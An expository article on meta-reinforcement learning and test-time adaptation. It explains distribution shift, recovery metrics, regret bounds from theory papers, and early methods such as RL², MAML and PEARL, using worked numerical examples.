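# Meta-learning and test-time adaptation in sequential decision-making: how far agents recover when their environment changes

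## What it means for an agent to adapt to a changed environment

In machine learning, an agent is a program that makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Examples include robots, game players and software assistants that run commands on a computer. An agent usually learns in one set of environments and then works in another, and its performance tends to fall when the two differ. One remedy is test-time adaptation, in which the agent changes its behaviour after deployment in response to what it experiences. Meta-learning prepares the agent for this by training it on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Most of the vocabulary for both comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

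### A game agent with swapped buttons

In a simple grid game, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It receives a reward of 10 points for reaching the goal square and −10 for hitting an obstacle. In this game, the *state* is the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles at a given moment. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that episode, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

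The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Now suppose someone swaps the left and right buttons after training. The goal and the points are the same, but the trained policy moves the wrong way whenever it should go left or right. Its score before it has learned anything from the new controls is its zero-shot performance. To do better, the agent must press a button, see itself move the wrong way, and adjust its later actions. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot do this, because the grid looks the same whichever way the buttons work. In *A Survey of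 Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) formally describe the identity of the MDP as a hidden part of the state, so the best policy depends on the history of what the agent has seen and done, or on a sufficient summary of it.

### What can change, and when

Swapped buttons or a heavier load on a robot's back change the *dynamics*, so the same action in the same state has a different result. A change of *observation* affects what the agent sees but not the world itself, as when a camera is knocked out of alignment. A change of *reward* gives different points for the same moves. The rules about what is *permitted* can also change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer terminal, and gives the example of an agent that intends to save its output in a directory that has become read-only.

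Other schemes classify changes differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) has no class for permissions, so an action that no longer works would fall under dynamics. It adds classes for a different distribution of starting states and for a change in how the policy itself runs, such as lower numerical precision. A separate class for permissions is still useful because a refused command, unlike a heavier load, usually comes with an error message that names the cause.

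Distinguishing kinds of change matters because an agent can cope well with one and badly with another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on a 30-by-30 grid for 250 episodes, changed one component, and let learning continue for 150 more. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's success rate ended at 91%, close to its earlier 96%, while PPO's fell from 73% to 40%. When the agent's view of the grid was shifted by one cell in each direction, PPO did better, ending at 90% compared with 61% for DQN. The smaller differences mean little with only five runs per condition, but the results show that a claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" needs to specify the kind of shift.

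The timing of a change also matters. Someone may swap the buttons once before deployment or repeatedly during play. Wibowo and colleagues call the setting out-of-distribution if the change falls between training and deployment, and non-stationary if it happens while the agent is acting. In a new but fixed environment, what the agent learns stays true, so it can experiment early and use the results later. If the environment keeps changing, old experience can be misleading, so the agent also has to notice when that experience is out of date. Obstacles that move by the same rule in training and deployment are not a shift, because the agent already knows those dynamics.

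### Where the agent keeps what it learns

To adapt, an agent needs somewhere to store experience. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, find three such stores in use on robots: the context, a compressed summary, and the network's weights (the numbers set by training).

An agent that adapts in context takes its recent observations, actions and rewards as input, alongside the current observation, while its weights stay fixed. If the history shows that pressing left moved the agent right, a suitably trained network presses right to go left. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify this ability by whether performance rises as relevant history accumulates. The method is fast, but, as Zhang and Deng note, the computation required grows with the length of the history, and the agent loses an experience once it no longer fits in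 the context window.

Instead of keeping the whole history, the agent can summarize it as a short description of the environment. For the game, one number could indicate whether the buttons are normal or swapped. For a walking robot, the description might represent load and friction. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train one policy that takes the hidden parameters as an extra input, then estimate those parameters from recent history at test time. The estimate can settle within moments, but it can only represent the kinds of variation covered in training. If someone also swapped up and down, the single number would have no value that represents that change.

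Test-time training changes an agent's weights during deployment, in small steps that reduce a measured error. Weights can hold more information than a summary and take up no room in the context. However, changing them is slower and takes more computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. An agent can also use both its context and its weights to adapt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination with a language-model agent that worked through streams of related tasks. Mean success was 28.8% without adaptation, 49.4% with past attempts in the context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated the weights, so most of the gain in this setting came from the context.

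Adaptation also depends heavily on which signal the agent receives. The classic signal is reward, which the agent has to observe to learn an unknown reward function. Beck and colleagues point out that measuring reward after deployment may require expensive sensors. An agent with a model of its environment can also use prediction error, the difference between what it expected to see and what it saw. In the game, this exposes the swapped buttons after a single press, long before the agent scores any points. However, a model that predicts only observations would not detect a new penalty for hitting obstacles. Estimating a summary can work from sensor history alone, because training has taught the network how a heavy load affects the movement of the joints. Language agents can also use text. Those of Mirtaheri and colleagues receive feedback such as the number of software tests passed, and an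 error message like "permission denied" carries far more information than a reward of zero.

### Training for adaptation

Meta-learning has two nested loops. The *inner loop* learns within one environment. It takes the data D the agent has collected so far and returns the parameters φ of a policy, which Beck and colleagues write as φ = f_θ(D). The *outer loop* runs during training. It draws an environment from a large collection, runs the inner loop in it, scores the resulting policies, and adjusts the parameters θ so that the inner loop learns better next time. In the game, the outer loop would run over many button layouts, and the inner loop would be the few presses the agent uses to work out the current layout. Meta-learning is called meta-reinforcement learning when all the tasks are reinforcement-learning problems. Its two best-known algorithms are MAML, whose inner loop updates the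 policy's weights, and RL², whose inner loop updates a recurrent memory.

The outer loop maximizes the expected return summed over the episodes of a trial, which is the agent's whole stay in one environment. The designer chooses how many initial episodes to leave out of the sum. The agent can explore without penalty in those episodes, so it learns to take more risks in them. If none are left out, every mistake counts from the first step.

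Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike meta-learning, has no outer loop. Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot chef. One could train the robot in a single kitchen and continue training it in the customer's, but nothing in the first stage would prepare it for the second. Meta-reinforcement learning would train it in many kitchens so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes transfer learning, the family to which fine-tuning belongs, as meta-learning with just one base task. This is formally correct, but much of what a learner gains from the outer loop is knowledge of how tasks differ, which it cannot get from a single task. Meta-learning needs much more training data, however, and the learning procedure it produces may generalize less well to tasks unlike those in the training set.

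Domain randomization, like meta-learning, trains across many versions of an environment, with random masses, friction or lighting. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) explains that the aim is a policy that solves the task directly in all of them. Meta-learning in the style of MAML instead looks for weights that respond well to an update. Randomization therefore suits cases where a compromise exists. A cautious gait may work on both rough and slippery floors, but no compromise exists for a button that means left in half the games and right in the other half.

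Randomization is also limited by its range. *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) reports a clear benefit within a range of 70% to 130% and none far outside it. A policy built for robustness can also be a poor starting point for learning. In the simulations of *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (2019), the randomized policy was the better one before adaptation, but in two cases it got worse as it adapted.

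The distinction is less clear when the policy has a memory. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) hypothesizes that memory and very diverse training together produce "emergent meta-learning", in which the network adjusts itself during deployment even though nobody designed an inner loop. Experiments can test this, because if the network does adapt, its performance in a new environment should improve with experience of that environment.

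### Measuring recovery

Wibowo and colleagues propose separate measures for several aspects of recovery. They rescale performance to run from 0 to 1 and compare a window of time before the shift with a window after it. The *immediate shift impact* is the change in performance at the first measurement after the shift, before the agent has learned from it. *Recovery time* is the time from the shift until performance passes its lowest point and then reaches a preset target. If the agent never reaches the target, its recovery time is the full length of the window after the shift. The final level is performance at the end of that window. A combined "shift adaptation score" increases with average and final performance and decreases with recovery time. *NovelGym* (2024) also compares how long the agent takes to solve the task before and after the change, which shows when an agent succeeds as often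 as before but more slowly.

Such numbers can be misleading. After the slip in its view, DQN fell from 96% success to a low of 17% and ended at 61%, with an average recovery time of 128 episodes out of a possible 150. Yet its immediate shift impact was less than two percentage points, because every success rate in the experiment averages the preceding 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower it by at most two points. The recovery target was also 90% for all three algorithms, although PPO's success rate was only 73% before the shift. PPO could therefore regain everything it had lost and still count as unrecovered.

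For comparing cases as different as robots and web agents, a fraction is handier:

recovered share = (adapted − unadapted) / (pre-shift − unadapted)

If an agent scores 100 before the shift, 40 just after it and 70 once it has adapted, its recovered share is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or one half. This fraction becomes erratic when the initial drop is tiny, so papers should report the raw scores with it.

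The old score may also be the wrong standard for measuring recovery. Suppose that no policy can score more than 75 in the new environment. The agent has then recovered 30 of the 35 points available, or 86% rather than half. A dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), classifies changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer (a door now needs two keys), a *shortcut* makes it shorter (the door is now unlocked), and a *delta* leaves its length unchanged (the door needs a different key). After a shortcut, an agent may match its old score while still fetching a key it no longer needs, so comparing it with that score can overstate how well it has adapted. *NovGrid* (2022), which presents the grid world behind these examples, shows an agent that took about 300,000 steps to settle after a change,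 at a reduced reward of 0.8. We cannot tell from that reward alone whether the agent adapted poorly or the task became harder.

One way to estimate the best performance possible after a change is to train a separate policy for each condition, as *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* does. This requires a new training run each time, and the resulting policy may fall short of the best. If an agent was still improving when the environment changed, it also needs to be compared with a copy that never experienced the change. PPO's average success rose from 73% to 76% after its view shifted, but runs without the shift had even higher success, so the shift did reduce performance.

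Language agents often have no unadapted score, because they can adapt within a single attempt. Singh and colleagues therefore report an *adaptation gap*, the success rate on the original task minus the success rate on a changed version where the agent must discover the change. Their *recovery fraction* resembles the recovered share, but its numerator is the improvement when the instructions disclose the change. It measures how much of the loss disappears when the agent no longer has to discover the change.

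So far we have ignored the points the agent gives up while it learns. Suppose the agent spends its first 10 episodes trying things out, scoring 10 in each, and then scores 70 in every later episode. Over 20 episodes it collects 800 points, the same as if it had never adapted and had scored 40 every time. Over 100 episodes it collects 6,400 points, compared with 4,000 if it had never adapted.

| Score taken as "adapted" | Recovered share if the yardstick is 100 | Recovered share if the yardstick is 75 |
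|---|---|---|
| Final level: 70 | 50% | 86% |
| Average over 100 episodes: 64 | 40% | 69% |
| Average over 20 episodes: 40 | 0% | 0% |

*Regret* measures the same loss in points. It is the difference between the total reward the best policy for that environment would earn and what the agent earns, over all episodes, including those spent learning. With a best score of 75, the agent's regret over 100 episodes is 1,100, including 650 from the 10 episodes of trying things out. Without adaptation it would be 3,500. Published protocols differ in how much of this loss they count. Mirtaheri and colleagues score the agent on every task before it learns from that task, so early failures lower the result, but they don't score further practice rounds on the same task. No learner can avoid all regret, since it cannot know what a button does before pressing it.

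## What even an ideal learner loses in an unfamiliar environment

To work out how much regret is unavoidable, theorists study an ideal learner that remembers everything it observes, draws the correct conclusions and has unlimited computing power. Whether trained networks come close is a separate, empirical question. Even an ideal learner can lose reward because it has to search, and the expectations it starts with from training may lead it to search in the wrong places.

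### A search among ten doors

Suppose an agent opens one of ten doors in each episode. The same door always gives 1 point, and the other nine give nothing. An agent that knew the right door would earn a point in every episode, so regret here is the number of episodes without a point.

An agent that picks a door at random and never changes its choice earns 10% of the maximum on average, however long it stays. A learner tries the doors in turn until it finds the paying one, then keeps opening it. Over 5 episodes, it earns 5 points if the first door is the right one, 4 if the second is, and so on down to 1 for the fifth. Each case has a probability of one in ten, so the expected total is (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 1.5 points, or 30% of the maximum. Over 50 episodes, the learner always finds the door, opens wrong doors in 4.5 episodes on average, and earns 91%. If all doors are equally likely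 to be the right one, no strategy can do better, because an agent that has opened t doors has at most a t-in-10 chance of having found it.

Training can narrow the search. In Bayesian terms, an agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and updates it with evidence to get a *posterior*. Suppose training leads the agent to expect a reward from one of two particular doors. If this is correct, it finds the right door on the first or second attempt and loses half an episode on average. If both doors are bad, it wastes two episodes before it starts on the other eight. Its expected total over 5 episodes is (3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75 points, half of what it would have earned with no prior knowledge.

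| How the agent starts | Lost in 5 episodes | Earned over 5 | Lost in 50 episodes | Earned over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one door at random and keeps to it | 4.5 | 10% | 45 | 10% |
| Learns, with all ten doors equally likely | 3.5 | 30% | 4.5 | 91% |
| Learns, with a correct prior on two doors | 0.5 | 90% | 0.5 | 99% |
| Learns, but tries two bad doors first | 4.25 | 15% | 5.5 | 89% |

Over 50 episodes, an agent with the wrong prior loses just one episode more than an agent with no preference. Both the harm from a bad prior and the benefit of a good one are greatest when the agent has little time.

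How much of the loss is unavoidable depends on how the rewarded door was chosen. If it was drawn at random from all ten, every agent loses at least 3.5 of the first 5 episodes on average. If it was drawn at random from two known doors, the unavoidable loss averages half an episode, and an agent that searches all ten loses three more episodes than necessary.

### Why an unfamiliar environment is partly hidden

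The agent can't see which door holds the reward. But *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that similar uncertainty arises even when the agent can see everything it needs. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that identifies the enclosure, or it can peek through the windows of each habitat, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. But if it has seen too few maps to read new ones reliably, and misreads more than 5% of them, it would have done better to peek.

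Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. "Epistemic" means that the rest is hidden because of the agent's limited knowledge. After training on evidence D, many environments M may still be consistent with what the agent has seen, and the posterior P(M | D) gives the probability of each. At the start of every episode, one environment is drawn from this posterior and stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s.

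If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this constructed POMDP equals its expected return at deployment, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the one that generalizes best. Such a policy usually needs memory, as in meta-reinforcement learning, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about M. Ghosh and colleagues extend this point to ordinary training on a limited set of levels or images, where the hidden information is unintended.

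A guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, illustrates this. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses the agent 1 point and lets it guess again, up to 20 times. DQN, trained on 10,000 pictures, learned one answer for each picture. If that answer was wrong on a new picture, it repeated the answer until it ran out of guesses. Two simple variants had the same training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried each label in turn, from most to least likely.

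Elimination is the best possible policy here. Suppose the agent's training justifies a 90% probability for one label and 10% for another. Elimination then makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. Always guessing the more likely label makes 2, because one time in ten the agent uses up all 20 guesses. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing the labels with probabilities of 75% and 25%, which are proportional to the square roots of 90% and 10%. This gives about 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

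A policy can also be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do worse than random choice, as Ghosh and colleagues prove with examples like the following. Suppose one action earns 1 point in 99% of environments but loses 150 in the rest, while another always earns 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99% of environments, but its expected reward is 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51 points per step. Choosing between the two with equal probability loses half as much on average.

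Sometimes an agent has to take an action purely for the information. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) tests this with 16 possible tasks, 20 options and ten choices per task. Each task had its own best option. Four other options gave little reward but could quickly reveal which task the agent was in. *Thompson sampling*, which draws a task at random from the posterior before each choice and takes the best option for that task, never tried these four because none of them is best in any task. A "knowledge gradient" learner, which estimates how much an observation would improve its next choice, began with them. Given the correct prior, it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. One of those versions had the same correct prior, so accurate expectations are of limited use to an agent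 whose decision rule gives no value to information.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, called LEEP, on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Where the four disagree, it therefore still gives some probability to the action each one prefers. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of a random policy, while LEEP avoided the decline.

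Ghosh and colleagues picked four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The result is good evidence that agents should hedge when their training leaves them uncertain. But LEEP's policies have no memory, so it doesn't test whether agents gain by gathering information and acting on it.

### How much pre-training can save

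The fixed choice among ten doors is a small case of a general result. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that trains on environments from some distribution and then has to commit to a policy for a new one, without learning from it. Their proof uses M environments with one state and one step, where only one action gives a reward of 1 and that action is different in each environment. No policy can have an average reward higher than the probability of the most likely environment. If all M are equally likely, the agent loses at least (M − 1)/M of the maximum reward, which is 90% for ten doors, however much it trains.

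This lower bound compares the agent with a policy made for its current environment. Training can still find the best compromise across the distribution, and Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that does so from a limited number of sampled environments. But with ten equally likely doors, the best compromise earns only 10% of the available reward on average. When the best actions conflict across environments, the agent has to learn after deployment to do better.

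Ye and colleagues then allow the agent K episodes in the new environment and ask how much pre-training reduces its regret. They first compare an agent that knows the exact distribution of environments with a standard learning algorithm without that knowledge. In their hard case, the informed agent's regret stays at least one-sixteenth of the uninformed one's as K goes to infinity, so even perfect pre-training improves regret there by at most a constant factor.

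The proof uses a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among several options with noisy rewards. Each option's average reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the prior distribution gives some probability density to every combination of averages. Knowing the prior therefore never rules out any combination, and two options can be so close that the agent needs very many trials to tell them apart. Early on, the agent relies mostly on the prior. But the prior contains a fixed amount of information, while the precision the agent needs keeps rising with K, so its own measurements eventually matter far more.

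The theorem still allows a sixteenfold reduction in regret, which would be very useful in practice, although Ye and colleagues conjecture that the true limit may be close to no reduction at all. The theorem also does not cover problems like finding the right door among 100 without noise, because there are finitely many distinct environments and a single reward shows whether a door is the right one. In that problem, an agent that tries the doors in turn loses 49.5 episodes on average, while one that correctly narrows the choice to two loses 0.5. The ratio stays at 99 to 1 however long both agents remain in the environment.

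Their second result is more encouraging and applies when K is fixed. The algorithm, *policy collection-elimination*, has two stages:

1. During pre-training, it samples many environments, learns a good policy for each, and tests every policy in every sampled environment. It then selects a small set of policies that covers almost all of them, and records the return it expects from each policy.
2. After deployment, it runs the policy with the highest expected return. If the average return strays too far from the prediction, it discards that policy and moves on to the next.

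The regret of this algorithm grows roughly as √(C·K), where C is the smallest number of environments that together account for at least 1 − 1/√K of the probability. Without pre-training, the usual guarantee is √(S·A·L·K), for S states, A actions and L steps per episode. If a game has 900 states, 5 buttons and 20 moves per episode, and a new version can rearrange the buttons in any of 120 ways, then S·A·L is 90,000 and C is at most 120. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee improves by a factor of about 27, because the agent only has to learn which arrangement it faces rather than the whole game.

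C can be small even when there are infinitely many possible environments. If the most common has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, C is 7 for 10,000 episodes and 10 for a million. If the probability is spread evenly over a huge number of environments, C is also huge and pre-training helps little. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, √(C·K), for the hardest distributions, so no algorithm could do much better than this one in general.

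These results assume that training and deployment environments come from the same distribution, that total reward per episode is at most 1 on average, and that the agent can learn and evaluate policies accurately during training. Under those conditions, the two results are compatible. The pessimistic result applies to very long deployments in environments that vary continuously, where the agent can always measure finer differences, while the optimistic one applies to limited deployments where a modest number of policies covers most of the environments the agent may encounter. A robot that has to walk within seconds of stepping onto ice is much closer to the second case.

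### When the agent knows every possible environment

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, go further and assume perfect training, so the agent has an exact description of all M environments and only has to find out which one it is in. They measure regret in the worst of the M environments, whereas Ye and colleagues average it over the distribution.

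Even this agent's regret can grow as √K in the worst case, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, because small differences in reward take many trials to detect. Telling apart two noisy options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, so K episodes are too few to reliably detect a difference of about 1/√K. An agent that chooses the worse option in every episode then loses about K × 1/√K = √K in total reward.

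The agent does better if the environments are clearly different. Mutti and Tamar use a condition called *separation*, which requires that for any two environments, the agent can find some state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least a fixed amount λ. The agent can then compare two candidates by going to the state where they differ most, trying the action there repeatedly and eliminating the candidate that fits the results less well. When one candidate is left, the agent runs the best policy for it. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of K. The agent still needs somewhat more evidence for a longer stay, because it would lose more reward if it identified the wrong environment.

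The effect of the number of candidates, M, is harder to avoid. The elimination procedure's regret guarantee is proportional to M², and Mutti and Tamar prove that under separation alone, any algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to M. Training on a wider range of environments may therefore lengthen the search after deployment, even if the agent has learned each one perfectly.

Additional structure shortens the search. If 100 environments fall into ten groups of ten, the agent can identify the group first and then the member, which replaces the factor of 100² = 10,000 in the guarantee with 10² + 10² = 200. Mutti and Tamar's example is a film recommender that finds a user's favourite genre before it tries individual films. If each test can eliminate half of the candidates, about seven rounds are enough. An agent may also have a "revealing policy", which it can follow first to collect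 the necessary evidence in any of the environments before choosing how to act.

The agent also takes longer to identify its environment when λ is small. One press can reveal a swapped button, but slightly lower friction changes each step only a little, so the agent needs many steps to detect it. Mutti and Tamar's upper bound grows as 1/λ⁴ and their lower bound as 1/λ, so it is uncertain how quickly the loss grows as λ shrinks. But small differences often matter less. Two floors that are hard to tell apart may suit the same gait, and then the robot doesn't need to know which one it is on. Policy collection-elimination partly exploits this by collecting policies instead of environments.

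### The cost of a wrong prior

So far the agent's prior has mostly been correct. Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much reward Thompson sampling loses when it starts from a wrong one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Let B be the largest possible gap in average reward between the best and worst options. Over K choices, the wrong prior costs at most

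2 · K² · ε · B

compared with Thompson sampling from the correct prior. One factor of K comes from the number of chances to go wrong. At each step, the error in the prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average, so the two learners diverge at some point with a probability of at most 2Kε. The second factor of K is the damage, since after diverging they can differ by B on each of up to K choices.

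With K = 5 choices, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 1 point out of a possible 5. With 50 choices, the bound is 100 points, although the agent could earn only 50. The bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2K), so an agent that makes more choices needs a more accurate prior. Simchowitz and colleagues show that losses can actually grow as K²ε when the number of options far exceeds the number of choices, because the agent never has time to recover. In the ten-door example, by contrast, the harm from a wrong prior levelled off at one episode.

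Over a very long stay, an agent can recover from almost any prior that gives the true environment some probability, however small, which Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth". Recovery may still be slow. Suppose that the right door gives a reward only half the time, so that one failure no longer rules a door out. The agent puts 99% of its prior on two bad doors and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other eight. If it always opens the most likely door, it will fail nine times at each bad door, wasting 18 episodes, before it tries any of the others. If it had given the other eight doors no probability, Bayes' rule would never lead it to them.

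A prior can also get the average rewards roughly right but miss how the options are related. In another experiment, Simchowitz and colleagues used six options in two groups of three, with rewards that tended to be high or low together within a group. One learner used practice tasks to estimate only the average reward of each option. Another also estimated the correlations, so it could learn about a whole group from one observation. After 5,000 practice tasks, a lot for a problem with only six options, the second learner came close to the performance of one with the correct prior, while the first levelled off much lower. The K² bound extends to full sequential problems with hidden states, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that estimating a prior for those problems may be much harder.

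### Environments outside the training distribution

If deployment environments come from a different distribution, more training of the same kind may not correct the prior. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between an agent's average return on n training tasks and its expected return on tasks from the new distribution, in both cases after adaptation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the difference is at most

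[√(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂)] / (1 − γ).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the training and deployment distributions and is zero when they are identical. I₁ measures how much the meta-learned parameters depend on the specific training tasks, and its effect generally shrinks with more training tasks. I₂ is the average information each adapted policy contains about its own task.

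Training on more tasks does not change D. Liu splits D into the mismatch in starting states, in dynamics and in rewards, so one can tell from the bound which kind of shift is responsible. The model assumes that the agent sees the full state, so the bound has no separate term for a misaligned camera. Simchowitz and colleagues instead use one distance for the prior as a whole.

The bound is detailed, but it quickly becomes too loose to use. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so once D reaches 0.5, the first term alone is larger than any possible loss. Liu's formula also takes the largest change in dynamics and reward at any state and action and multiplies it by the number of steps in the episode. In an episode of 100 steps, a divergence of 0.005 at a single state and action is enough to bring D to 0.5, even if the agent rarely goes there. The bound also measures how unusual a change is, which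 can differ greatly from how hard the change is to learn. If pressing left always moved the agent left in training and never does so after deployment, D is infinite, yet an agent could discover this change with one press.

Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks and deploying on only some of them. Adding training tasks unrelated to the deployment tasks may then not improve the guarantee and can even weaken it. This agrees with Mutti and Tamar's finding that more candidates can mean a longer search. Neither result shows that variety always hurts, and a broader collection may be the only one that contains the environment the agent will meet.

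The term with I₂ generally remains however many training tasks there are, and Liu interprets it as a bias that meta-reinforcement learning cannot fully remove. That conclusion is too strong, because the term is part of an upper bound, and the actual loss may be zero even when the bound is positive. Showing that a loss is unavoidable requires a lower bound.

By that test, no algorithm can avoid the loss from committing to one policy when the best actions conflict, or the loss from having to tell apart environments that the agent has good reason to consider possible. Noise and a large number of candidate environments increase the second loss, and even perfect training doesn't remove it. A poor prior makes the agent spend extra episodes on doors that training wrongly favoured or that better training would have ruled out. If the agent repeats a wrong label or ignores an informative option, its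 decision rule is at fault, which better training could also correct.

An experiment could estimate the two parts by training a second agent on the deployment distribution, without revealing which environment it will face. The second agent's regret is an upper estimate of the loss from searching, since that agent may fall short of the ideal. The original agent's additional regret is the loss from training on a different distribution. With two equally likely doors and 5 episodes, an agent trained to expect any of ten doors would lose 3.5 points on average, 0.5 from searching and 3 from its prior.

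## Early meta-reinforcement learning and its comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers developed several ways to train a neural network to learn quickly in a new environment. RL² stores what it learns in a recurrent memory, MAML updates the network's weights, and PEARL and VariBAD infer a compact representation of the task. All four did well in their first tests, but most of those tests varied one feature of a single problem, such as the target speed of a running robot. Results were weaker when the tasks varied more widely, and in 2022 ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat meta-reinforcement learning on such tasks.

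### RL²: learning in a recurrent memory

At the time, a reinforcement-learning agent needed the equivalent of almost 40 days of play to master an Atari game that a person could master in two hours. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, proposed using a slow learning algorithm to train a network that acts as a fast one. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

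1. Draw an environment at random and clear the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended.
3. When an episode ends, restart the environment but keep the hidden state. Continue for a fixed number of episodes, which together form a trial.
4. Adjust the weights with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to increase the total reward over the whole trial.

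Because later episodes count towards the total reward, the network gets more reward by using the early ones to identify its environment. After training, the weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in the hidden state.

The first tests included bandit problems in which each option paid out with its own unknown probability. With 5 options and 10 choices, RL² earned 6.7 points on average, level with the best hand-designed algorithm, while random choice earned 5.0. With 50 options and 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 points, compared with 249.6 for random choice and 463.7 for the Gittins index, a method from bandit theory. RL² therefore achieved 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random choice. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that method's performance, so the network was capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement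 learning in the outer loop had not found it.

RL² also learned to find a target in small mazes from camera images. On 1,000 new layouts, its successful paths fell from an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, because it usually remembered where the target was. Three more episodes brought no further improvement, perhaps because training trials had only two episodes. In mazes larger than any in training, the average still fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

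### MAML: weights that are easy to adjust

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and trained the weights from which it starts. Let L_i(θ) be the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected return. The agent collects some episodes of task i with the initial weights θ, then takes a gradient step of size α:

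θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

It collects new episodes with the adapted weights θ_i′, and the outer loop uses these to adjust θ so as to minimize

Σ_i L_i(θ_i′) = Σ_i L_i(θ − α ∇L_i(θ)).

Ordinary pre-training would minimize Σ_i L_i(θ), the loss before any update.

Suppose a robot's speed is the product of two weights, w·u. Half of its tasks reward forward speed and the other half reward backward speed. Any fixed speed gains as much reward in one half as it loses in the other, so every pair of weights has the same average reward in pre-training. If both weights are 0 when fine-tuning starts, the gradient is also 0 and the robot never moves. If w = 0 and u = 1, the robot is still at first, but one gradient step of size 0.5 changes w to 0.5 or −0.5 and it runs in the required direction. The second pair scores higher under MAML, which measures reward after the step.

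The first reinforcement-learning tests were much like this example. In one, a point had to move to a hidden goal in a square. In the others, a simulated "half-cheetah" or four-legged "ant" had to run at a particular speed or in one direction, either forward or backward. Target speeds ranged from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant. Each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, except in the ant's direction task, which used 40 episodes.

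MAML performed well on the running tasks after two or three gradient steps. It adapted much faster than a policy that Finn and colleagues had pre-trained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned. In some cases, the pre-trained policy did worse than a network with random initial weights.

### PEARL and VariBAD: inferring the task

A third approach separates working out the task from acting on it. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduced PEARL, in which an encoder network turns recent experience, or context (states, actions, rewards and next states), into a probability distribution over a task variable z. A second network, the policy, takes the current state and a value of z as input.

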